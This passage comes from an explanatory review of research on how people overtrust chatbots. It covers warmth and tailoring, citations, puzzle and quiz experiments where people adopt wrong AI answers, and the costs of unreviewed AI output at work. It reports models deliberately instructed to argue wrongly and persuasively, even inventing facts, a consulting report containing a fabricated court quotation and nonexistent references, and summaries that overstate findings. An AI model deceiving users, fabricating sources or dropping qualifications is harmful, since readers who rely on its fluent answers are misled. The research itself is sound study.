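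The experiment measured impressions, and nobody had to act on the advice. Every answer was also false, so the results can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true from false or just makes them trust everything more. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites some evidence on this question from a 2024 study by Anderl and colleagues. In that study, people found information more credible and were worse at detecting inaccuracies when they read it in a conversation rather than in static text such as a Wikipedia page.

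### Warmth and personal tailoring

A friendly person usually seems less likely to mislead us, and someone who knows our circumstances can often give more suitable advice. But a chatbot's friendliness comes from its training and instructions, so it isn't evidence of good will. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to be warm can even make them less accurate. Tailoring may also be superficial, since a chatbot can explain a bad argument in terms of the reader's hobby.

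Yazan and colleagues asked 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror (bottlenose dolphins). A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers rewritten in a warmer style, with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis, emotional words and a friendly closing line. Everyone could search the web.

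When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if it was warm. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as familiarity with the topic, warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly range from an 8% increase in the odds to a nearly fourfold one. Warmth had a similar estimated effect when the chatbot was right, though this fell just short of statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree in general, without making them worse at spotting errors.

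Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people answered correctly. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still easily pick another wrong one.

The same team studied personal tailoring in a second experiment, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). They told 407 people in Britain about Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood barrier, where experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated, using the same prepared arguments with everyone. It added praise and emojis for one group, explained the arguments in terms of participants' work, studies or hobbies for another, did both for a third, and did neither for a fourth.

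The plain assistant was the most persuasive. When the assistant was only warm or only tailored, people's confidence in the experts fell about seven points less on a 100-point scale. An assistant that was both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Neither warmth nor tailoring changed people's trust in the assistant or detectably affected their decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

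Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade. Their design doesn't establish their other conclusion, that people are more likely to defer to an AI than to experts. The assistant had the last word, and no participants read the same counterarguments from a human or on a plain page, so people may have been responding to the arguments rather than to the AI. Because the question had no correct answer, the study also measured persuasion rather than overtrust.

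### Does warmth or competence matter more?

Apparent competence seems to affect trust much more than warmth does. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal competence and warmth. Fifty-eight people talked to every combination and rated each one on seven-point scales.

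Raising the chatbot's competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.3 points, while the same change in warmth increased it by only 0.6. Warmth had a larger effect on how human the chatbot seemed, raising those ratings by 1.3 points. Competence had no significant effect on them.

Raising competence from minimal to medium added 2.0 points to trust, but raising it from medium to maximal added only 0.3. Raising warmth above medium made no detectable difference. Commercial chatbots are probably well above the minimum on both, so making one even friendlier may do little for trust. In both experiments by Yazan's team, people rated even the neutral chatbots above the midpoint for warmth.

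Kadambi and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were accurate. A model told to act incompetent may well give worse answers, in which case people were right to trust it less. Their experiment shows that people care more about competence than warmth, but not how easily people are fooled by a model that only seems competent. Participants were also young, averaging 21 years old.

A second group of 57 people rated chatbots that varied in empathy. Trust rose when the chatbot seemed to understand their point of view, but not when it seemed to share their feelings. This also fits the idea that people look for signs of ability more than affection.

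### Citations and quotations

A citation suggests that the author has read the source and that it supports the claim. Human authors have a reason to get this right, because readers can look up the source and expose a false reference. Chatbots' sources are less dependable, as the EBU's test of news answers showed.

A link can help readers catch a wrong answer only if they open it. In the quiz with the warm and neutral chatbots, Yazan and colleagues used only working links in the prepared answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited, and the chatbot's own links accounted for only 1% of visits, excluding those to other AI tools. Many people did check elsewhere. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, while 63 never did.

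Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found that quotations can make a wrong answer more convincing. They asked 80 people to judge claims written to be hard to verify. Some participants read explanations that GPT-3.5 had written from Wikipedia passages. When the explanation reached the wrong verdict, they judged the claim correctly 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no help. Many said the explanations looked convincing, especially with quotations from the passages, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

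These comments are suggestive, but the researchers didn't compare explanations with and without quotations. Another group saw explanations with citations next to the full passages and was less likely to accept wrong verdicts. That improvement may have come from reading the passages rather than from the citations. Each group had only 16 people, and the model is now very old.

### How one good answer raises expectations of the next

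People also use one answer to predict how well a chatbot will do on other questions, as they do with other people. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is fussy about correcting grammar, whom we would expect to be good at constructing sentences too. Related human skills do tend to go together, but a language model may answer a hard question correctly and fail an easier one on the same subject.

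In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and reasoning puzzles.

When the researchers picked pairs of questions at random, most people didn't change their minds. They seemed to think the two questions were unrelated, and that knowing about a sitcom, for instance, was no evidence of being able to add. But people who did generalise were sometimes badly wrong. After seeing Llama 2 correctly solve an economics problem about saving and spending, people became more confident that it could answer a basic arithmetic question, which it got wrong.

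A more capable model can give its users worse results if they overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler, single-variable calculus. A user may correctly conclude that the first model is good only for arithmetic, and get right answers every time. The same user may trust the second model with all three subjects. If the questions are evenly divided among them, a third of the answers will be wrong.

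The researchers then compared people's expectations with the performance of eight real models. They gave credit when people were confident in right answers or doubtful about wrong ones. Wrong answers counted more when a user needed to be surer before relying on a model, and their weight followed the same formula as Kalai and colleagues' penalty for guessing.

For users who needed only 50% confidence, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. For those who needed 99%, it came last, but its score of 0.379 was close to the best, 0.392, from a much smaller model called Alpaca. The researchers also estimated people's beliefs with a program trained on the survey instead of asking about every model directly. The result supports the idea that capable models can lead people to trust them too much, but it is not strong evidence that today's models do.

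According to the same program, people are more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer than after a right one (an estimated 46% versus 32%). This would help users correct their expectations if they noticed the mistakes, but fluent mistakes are easy to miss.

### Do people question polished work less?

In *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic looked for signs of this in people's everyday use of Claude. "Fluency" in the title means skill at working with AI, not how easily a text reads. Anthropic analysed nearly 10,000 conversations from January 2026, about 12% of which produced an "artifact", such as a document, code or an interactive tool.

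In these conversations, people gave Claude more guidance but questioned its work less. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning.

People may check a finished-looking document less because it seems to need no further work. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* stresses that the data are correlational and offers other explanations. Some of these tasks may depend less on precise facts, and people may check the work outside the conversation, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. Anthropic also compared conversations that produced different kinds of work, rather than polished and rough versions of the same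 work. The data therefore don't support the causal headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output makes users less likely to check for errors*.

### Is fluency itself the cause?

To test whether fluency itself causes overtrust, researchers would have to present the same answers in smooth and clumsy prose, without changing the length or the stated confidence. They would then count how many right and wrong answers people accepted. None of the chatbot experiments described here did exactly this.

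The quiz by Yazan and colleagues came closest to isolating ease of reading, because its warm and neutral answers contained the same facts. But the warm answers also had emojis and extra sentences, and the neutral answers were fluent too. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a warm style can increase agreement with wrong answers, but it doesn't show the effect of ease of reading alone.

The nine-word explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment differed only in wording. "I am sure that the answer is A" and "I am not sure that the answer is A" are equally easy to read, so the difference in people's confidence must come from what the words mean. The results for longer explanations are harder to interpret because the content also changed. In one short explanation of a physics problem, GPT-3.5 wrote that it was not sure of its answer, which was correct, and then named a wrong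 answer as the right one. Long explanations also gave more reasons, which readers may sensibly give some weight.

The flood-barrier experiment offers some evidence that fluency alone doesn't make an answer more persuasive. The warm and tailored answers were easier to read than the plain ones, but warmth alone and tailoring alone each made the assistant less persuasive. When Yazan and colleagues took length and readability into account, these separate effects were no longer statistically significant. Since length and readability changed along with warmth and tailoring, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

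Fluency could also contribute to overtrust by removing a warning sign, an effect that such experiments would miss. Many people have learned that muddled writing can mean the author doesn't know the subject. A chatbot's wrong answers are rarely muddled, so readers don't get that warning, even if smooth prose itself doesn't increase their trust.

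## How far people follow wrong answers

People can find an answer convincing without acting on it. Two sets of experiments from 2026 measured what people did when a chatbot gave them wrong answers. Most people who saw a wrong answer adopted it, and access to a chatbot made people more confident in their own work. In both sets, the researchers made sure the chatbot would often be wrong, so the results are better evidence of how people respond to errors than of how often errors mislead them in daily life.

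### Puzzles with an optional chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

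In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chatbot, GPT-4o, next to each puzzle, which they could use as much as they liked or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

| | Opened the chat | Followed its answer after opening it | Solved the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
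| No chatbot | – | – | 45.8% |
| Chatbot right | 54.4% | 92.7% | 71.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 52.8% | 79.8% | 31.5% |

People with a chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when it was right, and about 14 points less accurate when it was wrong (Shaw and Nave's abstract gives 15). They adopted 80% of its wrong answers and 93% of its right ones, so they noticed only some of the errors.

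People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident than the others.

People who adopted the chatbot's wrong answers would sometimes have been wrong without it. Many people reach the same wrong answers unaided, and people working alone failed more than half of the puzzles. If the chatbot affected people only when they opened it, the whole 14-point fall in accuracy came from the 53% of cases in which they did, and accuracy in those cases fell by about 27 points. People adopted the wrong answer in 80% of those cases. By this estimate, roughly a third of the wrong answers they adopted replaced a right answer, and the rest replaced a mistake they would have made anyway.

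Shaw and Nave count every adopted wrong answer as cognitive surrender, their term for accepting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They infer the lack of scrutiny from the final answer, so someone who read the explanation carefully and was persuaded counts the same as someone who copied the answer at once.

### Why some reports give 73% and others 80%

The two widely quoted figures for how often people followed wrong answers, 80% and 73.2%, cover only cases in which a participant opened the chat and it gave a wrong answer. The 80% figure comes from the first experiment. The 73.2% figure pools all three experiments and a small extra online sample. It is lower partly because the pool includes people who had money at stake and learned after each puzzle whether they were right, and these people rejected more wrong answers. In 19.7% of the pooled cases, people rejected the chatbot's answer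 and solved the puzzle, and in the remaining 7.1% they rejected it but got the puzzle wrong.

The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* says that people accept wrong AI answers 80% of the time, but Shaw told PsyPost that the figure applies only when people chose to use the chat. The press often leaves out this condition. If we also count the times they left the chat closed, participants in the first experiment adopted about 42% of the wrong answers available to them. This lower figure better reflects the effect of having a chatbot available, while the 80% figure is more relevant to someone who has already asked one a question.

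### Time pressure, money and feedback

Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles but not clearly worse at rejecting the chatbot's wrong answers. In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one. About half had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had unlimited time. On the puzzle without the chatbot, 33% of the timed group answered correctly, compared with 47% of the untimed group. Among people who opened the chat, the timed group followed 72% of the chatbot's wrong answers and the untimed group followed 75%.

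Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right, far more than people working alone without time pressure. When the chatbot was wrong, its users solved only 12%.

In the third experiment, about half of 450 people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20%. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% compared with 88%), so they hadn't simply become more suspicious.

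However, wrong advice lowered their scores at least as much as the other group's. With money and feedback, people solved 64% of the comparison puzzles, which they did without the chatbot, but only 46% of the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, a drop of about 19 points. The other group solved 42% and 31%, a drop of about 12 points. Money and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general, so they had more right answers to lose. Each person did only one comparison puzzle, so these estimates are imprecise. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so they can't tell which one helped.

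Jones and colleagues tested the effect of feedback separately and found it was large. In one of their four experiments, 420 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then received advice on five of them. Some discussed each of the five with a language model, while others saw only a one-line hint. The advice was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all four. On the fifth, it always contradicted an answer the student had got right and felt very sure of.

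The table shows how often the students who had conversations gave up that right answer.

| | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. Students therefore learned to distrust a bad adviser only when someone showed them its mistakes. The researchers instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up, so these percentages don't describe an ordinary chatbot. But those instructions were the same whether or not students got feedback, so they don't explain why feedback helped.

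### Who followed most

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who said they trusted AI were the most likely to adopt its errors. Across the three experiments, each standard deviation increase in trust multiplied the odds of adopting a wrong answer rather than correcting it by about 4.4. People who enjoy effortful thinking and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to adopt wrong answers. Jones and colleagues also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were the hardest to persuade.

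The result for trust is hard to interpret because participants rated their trust after doing the puzzles, and someone who has just relied on a chatbot may feel inclined to say that they trust it. The result for intelligence may simply reflect that people who are good at puzzles can see when an answer is wrong, whatever they think of its source.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether people's answers were right or wrong. But people who don't know an answer can also say so, which researchers call suspending judgement. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when an AI offers an answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could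 always decline to answer.

The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably get them wrong. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always did. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the model declined 6%. The model had failed to reply to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with saved answers from the model. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people with AI declined 3%.

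The table shows the later experiments, in which some participants had money at stake. In each cell, the first figure is for people without AI and the second for people with it.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (812 people) | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Study 3 (843 people), with frequent reminders of the stakes | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
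| | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Study 4 (853 people), with advice shown automatically | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up right answers they knew or would have guessed.

They were also much more confident. In Study 2, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. The gap between confidence and accuracy, calculated as in the first section, was about 2 points without AI and 66 with it. This comparison is rough because people rated their confidence even on questions they had declined to answer.

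In Study 4, people with nothing at stake did about as badly as if they had copied every suggestion. One of the 18 saved suggestions, a green turtle, was on the researchers' list of acceptable answers. Another described white uniforms with blue trim, and "white" was also acceptable. Someone who copied everything would have scored about 6% or 11%, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the uniforms answer. The group scored 7%.

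### What money changed

Participants with money at stake earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they could expect to gain from answering only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. The money made them a little more cautious about the AI. In Study 3, they asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. They also got more answers right in all three experiments when they had AI.

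The money had much less effect on how often people admitted ignorance. It made no clear difference in Study 2. In Study 3, where the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, it raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken this effect, but they found no evidence of that in any of the three experiments. Even with money at stake, people with AI declined far fewer questions than people without it.

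This choice cost participants a lot relative to their pay. In Study 2, the payment rule implies that people without AI lost about 7 cents on average over the six questions, while people with AI lost about 38 cents. The basic payment for taking part was 30 pence.

### Advice that nobody asked for

In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared next to every question, whether or not the person wanted it. The results were close to those of Study 3, in which people had to request it. So an AI's answer can displace "I don't know" even when people don't seek it out. This matters for search engines, which increasingly put an AI summary above the results. But a search page also shows links, which may contradict the summary, while participants in Study 4 saw only the AI's answer.

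Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that when an answer is fluent, people need less before they feel they know enough to respond. The researchers didn't vary how fluent the answers were, so this remains a guess. People may just have trusted the AI. They may also have assumed that researchers who gave them an AI tool expected them to use it, although this wouldn't explain why they became so much more confident.

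### Overestimating one's own performance

People can also overestimate how well they did with a chatbot, even when it helped them. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two experiments, with 246 and 452 people, that match work by Fernandes and colleagues. Participants solved logical reasoning problems like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In the first experiment, people using a language model scored about 3 points above a normal baseline but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

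People using the model still overestimated themselves by 4 points. The model may not have caused the whole error, because people often overestimate themselves without AI too. Normally the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. With AI, this pattern weakened or disappeared, so people who did well were no longer much better at judging their own work than people who did poorly.

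This differs from overtrust in a chatbot because the belief is about oneself, but the two can easily go together when the chatbot produces most of the work. A student who overrates an AI-assisted essay has less reason to revise it, whether they credit the AI or their own editing.

### How far the results apply to everyday use

The main reason for caution is that the chatbots in these studies were wrong so often. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time because they told it to be, and GPT-4o might otherwise have solved many of the puzzles. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their model couldn't answer. In July 2026 they put the film questions to three newer models. By the researchers' own list of acceptable answers, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the six right. Someone who copied from either would have done far better than the participants who worked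 alone.

Nobody has tested whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right. They probably do, since the participants had no obvious way to know that this AI was usually wrong. Better models give people fewer wrong answers to follow, but people may be less likely to question an answer after seeing 19 good ones in a row.

The stakes were also tiny. A person asking about a drug dose has more reason to check than one who stands to lose 10 cents. The experiments suggest that stronger motives would help but can't show how much.

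Shaw and Nave also told their online participants not to use outside help, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people looked elsewhere. In everyday use, people can check answers by searching the web or asking a colleague, though having an AI at hand may make them less likely to. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less when answering medical questions, and performed worse.

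Jones and colleagues point out that everyday users seldom get the quick, clear feedback that made the students in their study more careful. The results of advice about diet or careers may take months to appear. A failed job application could be due to the chatbot's advice, the applicant or the competition. Some questions about history or relationships never get a definite answer.

The experiments are therefore strong evidence that people often follow a chatbot's wrong answers when they can't easily check them. They don't show how often this happens in everyday use, and the only harms they measured were losses of a few cents and some failed puzzles.

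### When deferring makes sense

Shaw and Nave's results also support a defence of relying on chatbots. Participants with access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, compared with 46% for people working alone. They did 25 percentage points better than people working alone when the chatbot was right and 14 points worse when it was wrong. If people had behaved the same way at other levels of accuracy, access would have helped them whenever the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time, and they would have solved about 67% of the puzzles with one that was right 90% of the time.

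Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to AI can be sensible. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article about their research, says it "may be entirely rational" in well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people. Most of us already rely on doctors and lawyers whose work we can't check. Shaw argues that AI differs from these professionals because it seems expert in everything and rarely expresses doubt, so people get fewer reminders to think for themselves.

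Whether it is sensible to accept advice depends on what a person knows at the time. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain their AI's effect on people, because the AI was nearly always wrong. That doesn't follow, because the participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions the AI couldn't answer. If the chatbots they had used before were usually right, it was reasonable to accept this one's answers. Even an average confidence of 76 could be fair for a chatbot that is right about three-quarters of the time. The experiments show how much worse people do when they defer to a bad adviser, but not that the participants were foolish to defer.

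A better test is whether people change their behaviour when they learn that an adviser is unreliable. Jones and colleagues found that they do, but not enough. In their first experiment, students felt unsure about the fifth question, and the model again argued against their first answer. Students who had just seen it get four questions wrong still switched to its answer 61% of the time. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance because they were so unsure to begin with, and a higher rate is hard to justify given the model's record.

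Deferring to a chatbot is most reasonable when people have some idea of how often it is right about that kind of question and when a mistake would do little harm.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also make mistakes by trusting an AI too little. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were fairly priced, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%, so rejecting the advice was more than twice as likely to cause a mistake as to prevent one. The four groups got between 62% and 67% of their judgements right, but would have got 75% right if they had always followed the AI's advice.

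This fits older research on human advice. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own opinion towards an adviser's, even when averaging the two would be more accurate. In a 2024 study by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, cited by Yazan and colleagues, people kept rejecting correct AI predictions even when the AI explained them.

People's confidence in their own opinion probably explains part of the difference. In all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who were surer of their first answer were less likely to change it. Most people have some idea of what a used car should cost, so they would probably be surer of that answer than of the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon, which few remember.

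The form of the advice also matters. In the experiment with 420 students, the model persuaded 42% of those who discussed the last question with it but only 17% of those who just saw a hint. Many studies that find under-reliance use systems that give a short verdict, so their results may understate how readily people follow a chatbot that can give arguments for its answer.

Chatbots can also be more persuasive than people. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The first time the adviser disagreed with them, people switched to GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and to a human's 50% of the time. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 guessed it was an AI, so knowing this didn't make them reject its advice. The human advisers were ordinary participants, not experts, and a physics teacher might have done better.

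### What people say in surveys

Many Americans say they are wary of AI, which seems inconsistent with how readily people follow it in experiments. In a Pew Research Center survey, 16% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). In the same survey, 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, The Next Web reported. In a CNN poll, 69% said they trusted AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for users, according to Good Morning America.

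Yet more people are using chatbots. Pew Research Center found that 49% of adults used them, up from 33% two years earlier. Its *Americans and AI 2026*, based on a February survey of 5,119 adults, reports that about a quarter used one every day and 38% of employed adults used one for tasks at work.

These attitudes and habits don't have to conflict. Someone can expect AI to destroy jobs, distrust the companies that make it and still believe what a chatbot says about a recipe. Some people who dislike AI are among the 51% who don't use chatbots at all. None of these survey questions covered how often a chatbot's answers are right, so the results can't show whether people overtrust chatbots.

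Pew Research Center (2026) found that people who get health information from chatbots are more likely to call it convenient than accurate. Some of them may know that the answers are unreliable and use them anyway because they are quick. Warning these people that chatbots make mistakes would add little, and they would still need a way to tell which answers are wrong.

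## Effects on communication at work

At work, people often rely on text that someone else asked a chatbot to write. For example, an employee asks for a draft email, report or meeting summary and sends it to a colleague, who acts on it without seeing the chat. The colleague may not know that a chatbot wrote the text, what the sender asked for, or whether anyone checked it.

### A meeting summary that loses a condition

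Suppose Tom and seven colleagues spend an hour discussing suppliers. They agree to switch to a cheaper one in March if its parts pass a safety test. Tom asks an AI tool to summarise the recording, and one line of the summary reads "The team agreed to switch suppliers in March." He skims the page, which is clear and well organised, and sends it to ten people who missed the meeting. One of them, Priya, who manages the contracts, cancels the current supplier's contract two weeks before the new parts fail the test.

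Tom may have missed the gap because he was at the meeting. He knew about the test, so he could fill in the condition from memory without noticing that it was missing from the minutes, which were all Priya had. Tidy minutes used to be a sign that a colleague had spent time working out what the group had decided. Tom spent about a minute on his, so their tidiness isn't evidence that he took care.

Checking the summary also takes Priya longer than it would have taken Tom. He could have compared it with his notes in five minutes, but she would have to listen to the recording or ask someone who was there. If all ten recipients spent ten minutes confirming the decisions, that would take 100 minutes in total. Most people won't check, and each may assume that Tom already has.

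It is also hard to know when to stop checking. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), points out that people usually know when they have finished writing something. But someone checking a text doesn't know whether it has an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. A missing condition is especially hard to find because every sentence on the page may look fine.

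### Summaries that claim more than their source

Language models often drop qualifications when they summarise research. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole group of people or things instead of only those studied, used the present tense instead of the past, or recommended an action.

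In one trial of young people with type 2 diabetes, the drug dulaglutide, given weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3 turned this into a claim that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The claim left out the doses and the time limit, much as Tom's summary left out the condition.

The table shows the share of 100 medical abstracts with at least one broad conclusion, and the same share for some of the models' summaries of them.

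| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy, as a careful user might, made most of the models less accurate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and the Claude models stayed closest to the originals overall. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why asking for accuracy reduced it.

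They also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with ones experts had written for a medical newsletter. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. But these experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have exaggerated more.

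The counting rule was so strict that changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counted, although many readers would hardly notice the difference. The models are also old now, so the percentages may not apply to current products. Summarising a medical abstract is also a different task from summarising a meeting.

### Deloitte Australia's report

In 2025 the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte Australia delivered a 237-page report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for it. The report reviewed the department's use of automated penalties in the welfare system. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025), it contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment and references to academic work that doesn't exist.

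Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, first noticed a book that the report attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title seemed outside her field. He then found up to 20 errors in the report. A reader who didn't know Crawford's work would have had no reason to question that reference.

In the revised version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that offers OpenAI's models. Deloitte didn't answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had caused the errors, though invented references are a typical hallucination. In a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for not following "appropriate review and oversight processes". It refunded more than A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, or about 22% of the contract.

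The department said the substance of the report and its recommendations hadn't changed. Rudge considered the invented quotation more serious than the false references, because it misstated the law to a government that was relying on the report. The case is one of the better-documented failures of its kind, but it can't show how common they are. Similar errors may go unnoticed in reports that no specialist reads.

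### Workslop

When recipients notice a problem in AI-made work, they have to fix it or send the work back. *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "workslop" for AI-made work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to correct or complete it. The article says such work "shifts the burden of the work downstream" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

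Researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, a coaching company, surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States in September 2025. The table gives the main results from BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Received workslop in the past month | 40% |
| Sent workslop at least some of the time | 53% |
| Estimated share of all work received that was workslop | 15.4% |
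| Time lost per incident | 1 hour 56 minutes |
| Cost per affected employee | $186 a month |

Just under half of the workslop passed between colleagues at the same level, Fortune reported. About half of those surveyed thought less of senders' creativity, ability or reliability. Alex Liebscher, one of the researchers, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that nearly a third of employees said they were less willing to work with the sender again.

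BetterUp estimates that workslop costs a company with 10,000 employees $9 million a year. If 40% of them are affected, at $186 a month each, the total is about $8.9 million. But Liebscher also told Jacobs that each incident took only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender hadn't used AI. People had to correct colleagues' poor work before chatbots existed. If we count only the extra 20 minutes, the cost falls to about $32 a month per affected employee, or roughly $1.5 million a year for the company.

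Even this lower figure relies on people's memories. The Next Web notes that respondents estimated the time themselves and reported their own salaries. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the problem. Its page presenting the results, *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, advertises a platform that the company says turns spending on AI into better performance.

The survey could understate or overstate the problem. Priya wouldn't have reported Tom's summary, because she thought it was fine. Other respondents may have blamed AI for bad work that a colleague wrote without it, since people often can't tell AI writing from human writing.

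A preprint called *Workslop* reports similar results from a survey of 962 American desk workers: 38% had received workslop and 52.7% had sent some. These figures are so close to BetterUp's that the preprint probably comes from the same project, so it shouldn't count as an independent replication. Respondents were more likely to send workslop if they trusted AI highly, had little say over how they used it, worked for an employer that encouraged its use, or felt unsafe admitting problems at work. The link with high trust is what we would expect if overtrust leads people to skip checking. But the survey didn't measure whether their trust was excessive, and a correlation can't show that trust caused the behaviour.

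The evidence from 2026 adds little about how common workslop is. *ה-AI חסך לכם זמן?* (2026), on the Israeli news site Walla, describes an international study in which about 66% of workers had spent extra time checking colleagues' faulty AI output. We can't compare this with BetterUp's 40% without knowing exactly what the researchers asked. *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, has complained about unreviewed AI output being passed to colleagues. It also cites growing demand on freelance marketplaces for people to fix AI work. These reports show that the complaint is widespread, but a good test would record how long recipients spend on AI-assisted work and on ordinary work.

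### Time saved on email

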